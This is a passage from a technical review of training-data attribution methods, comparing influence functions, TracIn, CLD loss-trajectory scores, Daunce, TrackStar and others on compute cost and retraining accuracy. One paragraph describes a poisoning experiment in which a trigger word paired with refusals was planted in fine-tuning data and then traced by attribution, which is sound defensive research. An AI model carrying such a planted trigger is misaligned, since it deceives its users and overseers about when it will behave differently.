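Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from a more general result. Suppose we draw the parameters w at random, with probability proportional to exp(−Σ βᵢℓ(w, zᵢ)), so that parameters with a low training loss are more likely. Each training image zᵢ has a weight βᵢ, normally 1. Write E for the average over draws. Differentiating the average loss on a query image q with respect to the weight of image z gives

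dE[ℓ(q)]/dβ_z = E[ℓ(q)] E[ℓ(z)] − E[ℓ(q) ℓ(z)] = −Cov(ℓ(q), ℓ(z)).

This is because giving z more weight makes parameters with a high loss on z less likely. If those parameters also tend to have a high loss on q, the average loss on q falls. For these models, losses that move together show influence exactly, without any assumption about gradients. However, the result describes models drawn from this distribution, and ordinary training produces models differently.

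In the frog model, the draws spread around the minimum with a variance of 1/16 for θ₁ and 1/4 for θ₂, which is one over the number of images that constrain each parameter. The table compares the resulting covariances with the effect of removing each image and retraining. As before, a positive value means the image helps.

| Training image | Covariance with the test loss | Actual change in test loss |
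|---|---|---|
| Green frog | +0.033 | +0.036 |
| Spotted frog | +0.094 | +0.097 |
| Green toad | −0.029 | −0.031 |
| Spotted toad | −0.156 | −0.125 |

The covariances rank the four images correctly. They differ slightly from the influence-function estimates because they include the curvature of each loss as well as its slope.

### Sampling around a large network

Sampling from the full distribution is infeasible for a large network, so Kreer and colleagues sample only near the trained parameters w\*. They add a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖², which makes distant parameters unlikely. Near a minimum, the covariance is then approximately a damped influence function. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes ordinary gradient steps, adds random noise to each and pulls the parameters back towards w\*. After each step, they record the loss on every training and query image. The normalised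 score is Pearson's correlation between two images' recorded losses, much like the pairwise loss-trajectory score but without the differencing.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses the same local method, calls the sample covariance an unbiased estimator. It is unbiased if the draws come from the intended distribution, but Kreer and colleagues warn that the sampler's usual guarantees may not hold for neural networks.

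The penalty also affects what the score measures. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, γ was 10,000 and the sampler weighted the training loss as if there were 200 examples, which corresponds to a damping constant of 10,000/200 = 50 on the average loss. The score therefore weights directions with curvature well below 50 almost equally, as a plain gradient dot product does.

Kreer and colleagues evaluated the method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which involves retraining on many random subsets of the training data, predicting each outcome by summing the scores of the examples in the subset, and computing the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes. On CIFAR-10, with a network of about two million parameters, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC, a leading approximation to influence functions. Both beat TRAK (computed from a single model) and the plain dot product of gradients, so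 the sampled losses contained information that the dot product lacked. But the LDS of every method varied substantially between random seeds. Kreer and colleagues say this may mean that the LDS is unreliable, or that influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

The method did worse on language. On Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method's LDS was 0.11 even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for the plain dot product. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling.

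The two methods sometimes give opposite signs for the same effect. For a query image of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different scales. Large perturbations affect the network's ability to recognise fruit in general, so the losses on lemons and oranges rise together. Smaller ones affect how it distinguishes the two, so improving its predictions on one can worsen them on the other. If they are right, whether a pair of images counts as aligned or conflicting depends partly on how far the parameters move. The same may apply to an ordinary training log, which covers both the large parameter changes of the first epochs and the small ones at the end.

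### Perturbing the training objective

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, get their perturbed models by fine-tuning. Starting from the trained parameters θ₀, Daunce trains K models, each on a random subset of the data and with an objective that pushes randomly for or against each example's gradient. The pushes average out to zero across models. In each model they shift the minimum by

Δ = H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇ℓ(θ₀, zᵢ),

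where the rᵢ are independent random numbers between −1 and 1. The attribution score is the covariance, or the correlation, between the losses on a training example and a query across the K models.

In a direction with curvature σ and gradient variance v, the shifts have a variance proportional to v/σ², because each model trains to its new minimum. The noise of ordinary training gave only v/σ. If v is proportional to σ, as it is for a classifier with accurate probabilities, Daunce's shifts therefore vary in proportion to the inverse Hessian. (The proof in the Daunce paper takes the variance of rᵢ to be 1 when it is 1/3, but this only rescales every score by the same factor.)

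On CIFAR-10, Daunce had a higher LDS than TRAK and LoGra, another method that compresses gradients, and about the same LDS as EK-FAC. Correlation gave a slightly higher LDS than covariance (0.130 against 0.124). Adding models raised the LDS quickly at first. The curve that Pan and colleagues fitted levels off at 0.16 and gets 90% of the way there with about 27 models. A correlation computed from 27 models has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the score for any one pair of images is still very noisy, even though sums over thousands of images can be useful.

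They also tested larger language models by removing the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics problems, removing between 500 and 3,000 examples chosen by Daunce reduced accuracy more than removing those chosen by LoGra. For Llama-3.1-8B, tested on following instructions, removing LoGra's choices reduced performance slightly more when 5,000 of 20,000 examples were removed, but removing Daunce's choices reduced it more when larger numbers were removed. The last comparison left only 2,500 examples, so this experiment does not test very precisely which individual examples matter.

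A simplified version of Daunce works without access to gradients. It drops the random pushes and fine-tunes each model on a different random subset, which anyone can do through a company's fine-tuning service. Its LDS on CIFAR-10 was only slightly lower than the full version's. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI models on 5,000 examples, of which 500 contained a trigger word and a refusal to answer. When a query with the trigger word produced a refusal, the top-ranked training examples included some with the trigger.

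In this version, an example's loss is likely to be lower in the models that trained on it, so the loss is partly a noisy record of which models those were. The experimenter already knows this, and could directly compare the models that trained on the example with those that didn't, as Feldman and Zhang did with 4,000 networks. With only a few dozen models, though, the estimates for single examples would be very rough.

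### What each approach needs

The methods differ most in when they need the target data and how many models they have to evaluate.

| Method | Target data needed first? | Extra training | Losses recorded for each training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | Yes | A few steps on the target | Two per target |
| ToV | Yes | Several epochs on part of the pool, each followed by one on the target | Two per checkpoint and target |
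| TACS | Yes | A short run on the target, plus trial runs to set its length | Two per target |
| Bayesian influence functions | No, if one saves the sampled models | Noisy steps around the trained model | One per sampled model (400 on CIFAR-10) |
| Daunce | No, if one saves the perturbed models | One fine-tuning run per perturbed model | One per perturbed model |

Training on the target is convenient for a single held-out set, but explaining 10,000 test images separately would take 10,000 altered models and a pass over the training set for each. Random perturbation uses one collection of models to score every pair of training and test images, but the collection must be large enough to limit noise. TACS can reuse its path for a new pool, and LESS can reuse its stored gradients for a new target.

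Someone with an ordinary loss log could use the simplest of these methods as a check. They could take one small step on the held-out data from the final checkpoint, then measure the training losses again. If the loss on a "conflicting" example falls, its negative score may only mean that the network learned it late. If the loss rises, the example's gradient opposes the held-out gradient at that point in training.

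## What each method costs to run

TracIn and influence functions need gradients for the training examples, while the loss-trajectory score needs only their losses, which the network already computes during training. How much computing this saves depends on whether those losses are accurate enough to use and whether the training run would have happened anyway.

### Counting forward and backward passes

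A forward pass computes the loss on an image, and a backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient. At each layer, the backward pass does two calculations, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs, each about as large as the forward calculation. If a forward pass on one image takes f operations, a backward pass takes about 2f. Measuring an image's loss therefore takes f operations, while computing its gradient or training on it once requires both passes and takes about 3f.

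In the CLD paper, Nagaraj and colleagues use this convention to estimate the cost of choosing a coreset and training on it. Suppose a proxy model trains on N images for T epochs, with Q images held out. A larger model with forward cost F then trains for T epochs on a coreset of k images. The total for CLD is

3NTf + QTf + 3kTF.

The method uses compute to train the proxy, measure the held-out losses after each epoch, and train on the coreset. Calculating the correlations adds almost nothing.

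In the ImageNet example, the proxy is a ResNet-18 that trains for 90 epochs on 1,268,355 images, and another 12,812 images are held out. A forward pass on one image takes 1.82 billion operations, so a forward pass on every training image takes 2.3 PFLOP (1 PFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). Training the proxy takes 623 PFLOP, and logging the held-out losses takes 2 PFLOP. The log stores four bytes per image per epoch, or 0.46 GB in total.

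The paper compares CLD with TDDS, a gradient-based selection method. After each epoch, TDDS computes every training image's gradient and measures its component along the epoch's overall gradient. This adds 623 PFLOP, so scoring the images takes about twice as much computation as with CLD.

However, DUAL and the forgetting score both need less compute than CLD. CLD's total is 905 PFLOP, including 280 PFLOP to train a ResNet-50 on 10% of the images. The total is 626 PFLOP for DUAL, which scores images by the network's uncertainty and average confidence over the first 50 epochs, and 560 PFLOP for the forgetting score, which needs only ten epochs on the full dataset. Nagaraj and colleagues report that CLD works about as well with only the first 45 epochs, which would reduce the compute for scoring to 312 PFLOP if the proxy's training stopped there.

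Some of the larger gaps in compute come from the settings. Scoring with EL2N takes 3,112 PFLOP because the paper assumes ten separate runs of the larger ResNet-50. Ten runs of the ResNet-18 that CLD uses would take 692 PFLOP.

### The same accounting for TracIn

This comparison applies the CLD paper's convention for counting compute, and its ImageNet example, to TracIn; the resulting figures are not from the paper. Computing the gradients of all the training images takes 3Nf, or 6.9 PFLOP, per checkpoint, which is 623 PFLOP for 90 checkpoints and 69 PFLOP for ten. A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters, so saving the checkpoints takes 4.2 GB for 90 and 0.47 GB for ten. An influence function needs the training gradients only once, from the final model, but also requires an approximate solver for the inverse Hessian.

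TracIn does not need a checkpoint from every epoch, because it adds up effects instead of estimating a correlation. On CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues trained for 270 epochs and used every 30th checkpoint. In a smaller experiment, they found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full score better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss levels off.

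The CIFAR-10 scores also used only the network's last layer. For a classifier, the gradient of that layer is the product of the layer's inputs and the errors in the predicted probabilities, both of which the forward pass provides. Last-layer TracIn therefore needs no backward pass and takes the same compute per checkpoint as measuring the losses.

The storage figures also assume that the checkpoints are kept for later use. If the held-out set is fixed in advance, one can compute TracIn's dot products during training, add them to a running total for each training image, and discard the old parameters. The totals take up about 5 MB.

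### When logged losses are free

The 2 PFLOP that CLD adds to ordinary training covers only the held-out images. For the training images, Nagaraj and colleagues count "no extra compute beyond the training pass", because training computes each image's loss anyway. But these losses don't match the definition of the score, because each comes from a different point in the epoch and from a randomly altered image.

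With 256 images in a batch, an epoch of the ImageNet run has about 4,955 updates. Each image's loss is logged when its batch is processed, and the order of the images changes every epoch. The logged loss change for an image can therefore cover anything from a single update, if the image comes last in one epoch and first in the next, to about 9,900, if it comes first and then last. The held-out losses all come from the end of the epoch.

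The random cropping and mirroring add noise to each loss, and the difference between two losses contains the noise from both. Suppose the true changes in an image's loss from epoch to epoch have a standard deviation of 0.1, and random cropping adds independent noise with the same standard deviation to every measurement. A true correlation of 0.60 with the held-out changes would then appear as about 0.35. The reduction would be larger for a photograph with a small bird near the edge, which some crops cut off, than for one in which the bird fills the frame, so the noise can change the ranking.

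A clean pass, which runs every training image through the network with fixed parameters and no random changes, solves both problems. At 90 checkpoints, clean passes take 90Nf, or 208 PFLOP, which is a third of the compute needed to train the proxy. The released code makes these passes by default, so it uses well above the compute that the paper estimates. Logging both kinds of loss in a single run would show whether the losses already computed during training give nearly the same ranking as those from clean passes.

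The table compares the options for the ResNet-18 example. The extra compute includes the held-out images, and the TracIn rows are for a training run that keeps its checkpoints.

| Method | Checkpoints | Extra cost (PFLOP) | With proxy training (PFLOP) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD, losses from training | 90 | 2 | 625 | 0.46 GB |
| CLD, clean passes | 90 | 210 | 832 | 0.46 GB |
| CLD, clean passes | 30 | 70 | 693 | 0.15 GB |
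| TracIn, all layers | 90 | 629 | 1,252 | 4.2 GB |
| TracIn, all layers | 10 | 70 | 693 | 0.47 GB |
| TracIn, last layer | 10 | 23 | 646 | 0.47 GB |

With the same number of checkpoints, clean-pass CLD takes a third of the compute of full TracIn, so full TracIn with ten checkpoints takes as much as CLD with 30 clean passes. Last-layer TracIn takes less than either. If the held-out set is fixed, the deliberate training step described in the previous section would give TracIn's dot products using two forward passes per checkpoint instead of a full gradient.

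### Whether anyone needed the run

A laboratory that is training a ResNet-18 for its own use needs to count only the extra compute, which ranges from 2 to 629 PFLOP. When the model is trained only as a proxy for scoring images, training accounts for most of the compute, so using TracIn at ten checkpoints instead of the losses that training already produces raises the total by only 11%.

A run made only for scoring also has to save more computing than it uses. By the paper's figures, training a ResNet-50 on all the images takes 2,801 PFLOP and CLD takes 625, so CLD would save computing with any coreset smaller than about 78% of the dataset. However, the paper counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation for ResNet-18 but as two for ResNet-50. Counted as one for both, the full ResNet-50 run takes about 1,400 PFLOP. A single run then saves computing only if the coreset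 is smaller than 55% of the dataset, or 41% with clean passes at every epoch. Training on a coreset of 75% would take more computing in total than using all the data.

A coreset saves much more compute if it is reused, for example to compare fifty network designs, because the proxy run only has to be done once.

### Language models that see most text once

A language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times. One pass gives each passage a single loss, so there is no change to measure. Two passes give one change, which is not enough to define a correlation. Three give two changes, and the correlation between two series of two changes is always +1 or −1, unless one series is constant. A useful log therefore requires extra forward passes to measure each passage's loss more often.

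Training once on a corpus of N passages takes 3Nf of compute, where f is the compute for one forward pass on a passage. Measuring every passage's loss at K checkpoints takes KNf, or K/3 times the compute of the training run. Using three checkpoints therefore doubles the total compute, and using 90 takes 30 times as much compute as training.

One could measure only a random 1% of the corpus. At 90 checkpoints, this would take 30% as much computing as the training run, but would give no scores for the other 99%. One could also use a small proxy model. The computing needed for a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with 154 million parameters needs about 1/52 as much as one with 8 billion. Training the small model for one epoch and measuring the whole corpus at 90 checkpoints would take about 60% as much computing as training the large model for one epoch.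 However, the scores would describe how the small model learned, and the large one might learn differently.

Loss logs are better suited to fine-tuning because the datasets are smaller and training often repeats them. But the log must come from the fine-tuning run itself, and Nagaraj and colleagues list needing losses from many checkpoints as a limitation when a model is available only as a black box.

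### TrackStar

Gradient methods have become practical for much larger models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar and applied it to a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model for two epochs on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar scored every passage rather than a preselected subset.

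TrackStar computes each passage's gradient once, from the final model. It rescales the entries by their typical size and uses random projections to compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers. It also applies a correction that approximates the inverse Hessian, and it scales every gradient to the same length to keep long passages from dominating the results. A passage's score is the dot product of this gradient with the query's, processed the same way.

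Computing one gradient per passage takes 3f, so doing this for every passage takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, or half of this model's two-epoch run. A loss log would take more compute than that from the fourth checkpoint onwards, but it would need far less storage. TrackStar's index of compressed gradients takes up 87 TB, while 90 losses per passage would fit in about 0.13 TB. Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per compressed gradient because of memory limits, although scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the gradients got longer.

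They tested the scores on questions about facts. For each question, they trained the final model for one step separately on each of the ten top-ranked passages and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar and 0.83 for BM25, a standard text search that matches words and needs no gradients. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, so someone who only wants to know where a fact appears in the corpus can avoid the computation an attribution method requires.

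In the same test, most of the improvement came from scaling the gradients to equal length, which takes almost no compute. A plain dot product of the rescaled gradients gave a rise of only 0.04 points. Scaling them to equal length brought the rise to 1.95 points, and the Hessian correction added the remaining 0.16.

### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes scores during training. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an example's contribution over every subset of the other examples. Under the usual first-order approximation, the examples' contributions within a single update add up, so each example's Shapley value is its TracIn term. Unlike TracIn with checkpoints, In-Run Data Shapley measures this term at every update that uses the example.

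Computing each example's gradient separately would be slow, because training software normally adds up the gradients in a batch and would lose the speed of batch processing. Operation counts do not include this slowdown, so they can make TracIn look faster than it is.

Wang and colleagues avoid forming the separate gradients. For a simple layer, an example's gradient is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs a and the gradient at its outputs b. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore

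(a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but the formula needs only two dot products of length 1,000. If the held-out example is in the same batch, one backward pass provides all four lists.

On a small GPT-2 model, this first-order version ran almost as fast as ordinary training. A second-order version, which accounts for curvature, took about twice as long as ordinary training. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing the gradients separately.

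The second-order version can reduce the credit given to an example that has copies. But it corrects only for examples in the same batch, so it misses copies elsewhere in the training set.

The overhead is also small only if the held-out set is small, because the method processes the held-out examples at every update, while CLD does so once per epoch. If each ImageNet batch of 256 included all 12,812 held-out images, training would take about 51 times as much computation. Using a random 256 of them at each update would still double the computation of ordinary training.

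Wang and colleagues also used the scores to clean a dataset. After training GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens, they removed the text with negative scores and trained again. The new run reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer iterations. If the first run were done only to clean the data, it would take four such runs to save as much compute as it used, or about eight with the second-order version. The efficient calculation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. For models trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, Wang and colleagues suggest using it as an approximation.

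### Traceprop

*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced a tool that saves compressed gradients during training. It also collects the curvature statistics for an approximate inverse Hessian in the same backward pass, so neither requires another pass over the data.

The tests used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time. LogIX, an existing tool for the same task, added 10.7% in its fastest configuration and 147.9% in its default one, mostly because the default makes a separate pass to collect curvature statistics. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX's fastest configuration added 27.0%. These percentages don't indicate the overhead for full pretraining, because gradients for all of a model's weights are much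 larger.

The speed did not reduce accuracy on a small transformer, where Traceprop and LogIX predicted the results of retraining about equally well. This was the only test that could measure a difference, because noise hid any on a larger model. Nautiyal also found that the gradients were not always worth computing. For finding mislabelled examples, self-influence did no better than the length of the gradient, with both reaching an AUC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The plain loss reached 0.70 without any gradients.

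Traceprop's method for separating the gradients does not work with batch normalisation, which makes each image's output depend on the others in its batch. The CLD experiments use ResNet-18, which has batch normalisation, so Traceprop's low overhead would not carry over to them.

### Answering a new query later

Some requirements matter only when a new question comes up after training, such as why the model misclassified a particular photograph. The methods differ in what data they need saved beforehand to answer it.

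| Method | What to keep | Work for a new query |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-trajectory score | Loss log and the parameters at each checkpoint | One forward pass per checkpoint |
| TracIn | Parameters at each checkpoint | Gradients for the query and every training example at each checkpoint |
| TrackStar | Final model and compressed gradients | One gradient and a search of the index |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Parameters at some checkpoints | An approximation similar to TracIn's |
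| Traceprop | Final model, compressed gradients and curvature statistics | One gradient and a search of the saved gradients |

In-Run Data Shapley is the most restricted method because it scores training examples against a validation set at every update. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls this a key limitation when the validation set is defined only after training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints for such cases, but this loses most of the speed advantage.

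To score a new photograph, the loss-trajectory method needs the 4.2 GB of ResNet-18 checkpoints as well as the loss log, because the log does not contain the new photograph's losses. The method therefore loses its storage advantage over TracIn, but its computing advantage becomes very large. With the checkpoints saved, scoring all 1.27 million training images against the photograph takes 90 forward passes, or about 0.0002 PFLOP. TracIn with ten checkpoints would need another 69 PFLOP, unless one had stored compressed gradients for every training image at each checkpoint.

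## How well the scores predict retraining

The direct way to check an attribution score is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Removing a single image usually has too small an effect to detect, so researchers remove many at once. Nagaraj and colleagues used two such tests, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and prediction brittleness, to evaluate the pairwise form of CLD.

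### The two tests on a small example

To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for a test image, researchers draw random training subsets of equal size, sum the attribution scores in each subset, and retrain a model on each. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' results on the image. It is 1 if the sums and the results put the subsets in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Researchers average the LDS over many test images.

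The table applies this to the frog-and-toad model. Each of the four subsets contains 10 of the 20 training images. A positive score means that the image helps.

| Subset | Green frogs | Green toads | Spotted frogs | Spotted toads | Test loss after retraining | Sum of TracIn scores | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.281 | +0.310 | −0.063 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.255 | +0.156 |
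| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.110 | −0.125 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.028 | +0.675 | +0.031 |

Subset B gives the lowest loss, followed by D, A and C. The influence-function sums put the subsets in the same order, so their LDS is 1. The TracIn sums give the order D, A, B, C and an LDS of 0.4, mainly because TracIn gives too little credit to the spotted frogs in B.

Adding the same constant to every image's score does not change the LDS. Every subset has ten images, so adding 0.3 to each score raises every subset's sum by 3 and leaves the order of the sums unchanged. A method could give every training image a negative score, which would rate them all as harmful, and still have an LDS of 1. So even a high LDS for the loss-trajectory score would not show that images with negative scores do harm.

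To measure prediction brittleness, one removes the k highest-scoring training images for a test image, retrains the model, and checks whether the predicted class changes. The metric is the share of test images for which it does, so it evaluates only the top of the ranking.

In the frog model, the output for the test frog is +0.5, and any positive output means "frog". The top three images by influence function are the spotted frogs. Without them, the output falls to −1 and the prediction flips to "toad". The top images by TracIn are green frogs. Removing three of them lowers the output only to 0.27, and six must be removed to flip the prediction.

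A method can do well on the brittleness test without ranking single images correctly. If the training set contains 50 copies of one frog photograph, each copy would have a low exact leave-one-out score because the other 49 remain, so removing the top-scoring images would leave all 50 in place. TracIn and the loss-trajectory score give every copy full credit, so removing the images they rank highest would take out all 50 and flip the prediction.

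### CLD against other attribution methods

For the LDS test, Nagaraj and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 and picked 200 query images at random. They tested subset sizes from 30% of the training set up to all but one image. For each size, they drew 100 random subsets and retrained ten times on each with different seeds, for a total of 1,000 training runs. The outcome for a query was the fraction of the ten runs on a subset in which the retrained network classified it correctly.

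Nagaraj and colleagues compared CLD with TRAK, TracIn, Arnoldi, FZ influence and datamodels. Arnoldi is an influence function that approximates the Hessian by its main directions of curvature. FZ influence, from Feldman and Zhang, compares networks that trained on an example with networks that did not. Datamodels are made by training many networks on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear function that predicts the output on a query from which images were in the subset. They used published scores for FZ influence and datamodels, and trained ten models for each of the other methods, including CLD.

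CLD trailed the methods that need more compute, and the gap narrowed as the subsets grew. The paper plots the LDS values and discusses them in words. It calls what CLD measures "distinct" from influence but close in behaviour to TracIn and TRAK. The LTC paper, by Nagaraj and colleagues, describes an experiment with the same network and the same numbers of queries, subsets and seeds, and reports the same findings in nearly the same words. The pairwise score is also identical in the two papers, so this is probably one study published twice rather than a replication.

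The gap between CLD and TracIn can narrow as subsets grow even if CLD gets no better. Large subsets share most of their images, so their results differ less. If each image had a fixed effect, the spread of results across subsets would be 40% smaller with 90% of the data than with 50%. With subsets that leave out a single image, it would be less than 1% as large as with 50%. The noise from retraining doesn't shrink in the same way, so every method's LDS moves towards zero and the differences between methods get smaller. Nagaraj and colleagues found a drop in LDS when the subsets left out one image, and they attribute it to the randomness of retraining. The ratio of CLD's LDS to TracIn's would be a better guide than the gap, because noise lowers both by about the same factor.

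Counting correct answers adds to the noise. If the networks get a query right in 98% of runs, all ten runs will be right for about 82% of the subsets, so those subsets tie. For a query that the networks get right half the time, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.16. If the choice of subset moves the true probability by about 0.05, even perfect predictions would reach an LDS of 0.30. The loss on the query would be a more sensitive measure.

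Adding up correlations may also put CLD at a disadvantage, because correlations don't reflect how much each image changes the model. However, correlations had a slightly higher LDS than covariances in Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so this may matter little.

CLD's best result came from the brittleness test, which used the same network and 200 queries, with five retraining runs for each removal. Removing the 800 images with the highest CLD scores, 1.6% of the training set, flipped the prediction for more than half of the queries. Removing the top images by TracIn or TRAK had a comparable effect, while removing those chosen by datamodels or FZ influence flipped more predictions.

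Chance cannot explain so many flips, so the top CLD images clearly affect the query's prediction as a group. Feldman and Zhang's networks lost little accuracy even when trained without about a third of ImageNet, chosen at random, so removing 800 random images from CIFAR-10 should change few predictions.

But there are simpler explanations than influence. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 800 images of the query's class would be 16% of that class, and they might be the ones that look most like the query. One could test this by removing 800 random images of the same class and, separately, the 800 most similar ones by a standard measure of visual similarity. One would also need to count how often predictions flip when nothing is removed, since the predicted class of some CIFAR-10 images changes between identical runs almost half the time. If CLD flipped clearly more predictions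 than visual similarity did, that would be good evidence that the loss log contains information that visual similarity misses.

### How accurate are gradient methods?

Matching TracIn is impressive only if TracIn itself predicts retraining well. Lee and colleagues ran a related test on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained on an equal mixture of web text and arithmetic. They scored blocks of 512 tokens once with MAGIC, which differentiates through every training update, and once with a single term of TracIn's sum, the dot product of a block's gradient and the held-out gradient at one checkpoint.

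The scores for a short window of training were checked by removing a random 1% of the blocks, retraining from the same checkpoint with the same data order, and recording the change in loss on held-out arithmetic problems. Everything else stayed fixed, so retraining added almost no noise.

| Scores | Model | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, four windows of 100 steps | 152M | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| MAGIC, windows of 100 steps | 86M | 0.57 to 0.94 |
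| MAGIC, window of 200 steps | 86M | 0.28 |
| MAGIC, window of 400 steps | 86M | −0.08 |
| MAGIC, full run of 30,518 steps | 86M | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| Gradient product, one checkpoint | both | −0.08 to 0.21 |

The 86M windows in the table used batches of 256 blocks, and the 152M windows used 512. Lee and colleagues warn that batch size and window length varied together across their tests, so the decline may not be due to length alone. The full-run figures come from two seeds with 12 subsets each. A rank correlation over 12 subsets has a standard error of about 0.3, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues also capped the derivative for the full run to keep it from overflowing.

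The gradient product did badly on the same subsets where MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99. Without retraining, its scores would have been easy to accept, because they placed arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, as expected for a test of arithmetic.

TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, so it might have done better. The optimiser may also be part of the problem, because Lee and colleagues trained with AdamW, while TracIn's formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient.

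Suppose the typical gradients for two parameters are 1 and 0.01. A training example has a gradient of (0.1, −0.02) and the held-out gradient is (0.5, 0.04). The dot product is about +0.049, so the example looks helpful. AdamW divides the training gradient by the typical sizes, which turns it into (0.1, −2). Its product with the held-out gradient is now −0.03, so an update on the example would raise the held-out loss. (This leaves out the running average of gradients, which spreads the example's effect over later steps.)

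### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues measured how much this mismatch costs. They compared SGD-influence scores with the actual effect of leaving an example out of a single update. They divide the errors into three kinds:

- configuration errors, where the formula does not match how the model trained, chiefly because it assumes the wrong optimiser;
- algorithmic errors, which come from treating the effect of a change as linear;
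- system errors, such as rounding and small random differences between computations on a GPU.

System errors were small. Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence to remove the optimiser mismatch. It follows the change through AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. The table gives the rank correlation with the actual effects for some of their settings.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
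|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Across all settings, the relative gains range from 10% to 500%. The 500% gain is the rise from 0.015 to 0.090 in the top row, where the corrected scores are still nearly useless. The gain for GPT-2 is smaller, at 97%, but matters much more.

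The remaining error comes mostly from the linear approximation. It grows with the number of updates still to come and with the learning rate, because larger steps take the model further from the point where the approximation holds. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues' short windows succeeded under similar conditions.

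The same limit affects how far ahead to look when choosing data during training. Deng and colleagues scored candidates by their predicted effect K updates later. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

Computing the loss-trajectory score requires no assumption about the optimiser, because the log contains the model's actual losses. But the optimiser matters if the score is interpreted as influence. A training example affects the held-out loss through the update it causes, and under AdamW that update can point well away from the example's gradient. The CLD coreset experiments used SGD with momentum, so they provide little evidence about models trained with AdamW, which include most language models.

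Matching TracIn is therefore a modest standard. TracIn probably predicts better for a CIFAR-10 classifier than one gradient product did for Lee and colleagues' language models, so their near-zero LDS doesn't carry over directly. Still, if CLD has a lower LDS than TracIn and only equals it on brittleness, CLD is best treated as a rough guide to which groups of images matter for a prediction, and the main argument for using it is that it needs little compute.

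### Harmful scores for indispensable data

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is relevant to interpreting negative scores. Their arithmetic data came in four formats, including worked examples with each step of the calculation written out. They looked at the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful scores in the window where the model first began to solve the held-out problems. The share of worked examples was 2.6 times its normal level in the helpful group and 2.4 times in the harmful group.

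They then continued training from the same checkpoint without any worked examples. The model solved none of the 200 held-out problems, compared with 148 on average when they removed an equal number of random blocks. The model therefore needed worked examples to solve these problems, even though they were very common among the most "harmful" blocks.

These two results are compatible. The scores estimate the effect of removing a few blocks and training for 100 steps. In those steps, one worked example may push the model slightly the wrong way while another corrects it. Removing the entire format for eight epochs is a much bigger change. However, deleting every block with a harmful score would remove many worked examples. The same could happen with conflicting examples under the loss-trajectory score, and neither the LDS nor brittleness would reveal it.

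Worked examples were also the only training data in the test's format, so part of their importance may come from teaching the model how to lay out an answer rather than how to calculate. In a separate evaluation, Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models solved up to 99% of problems written in a familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems written in English.

### Format and content

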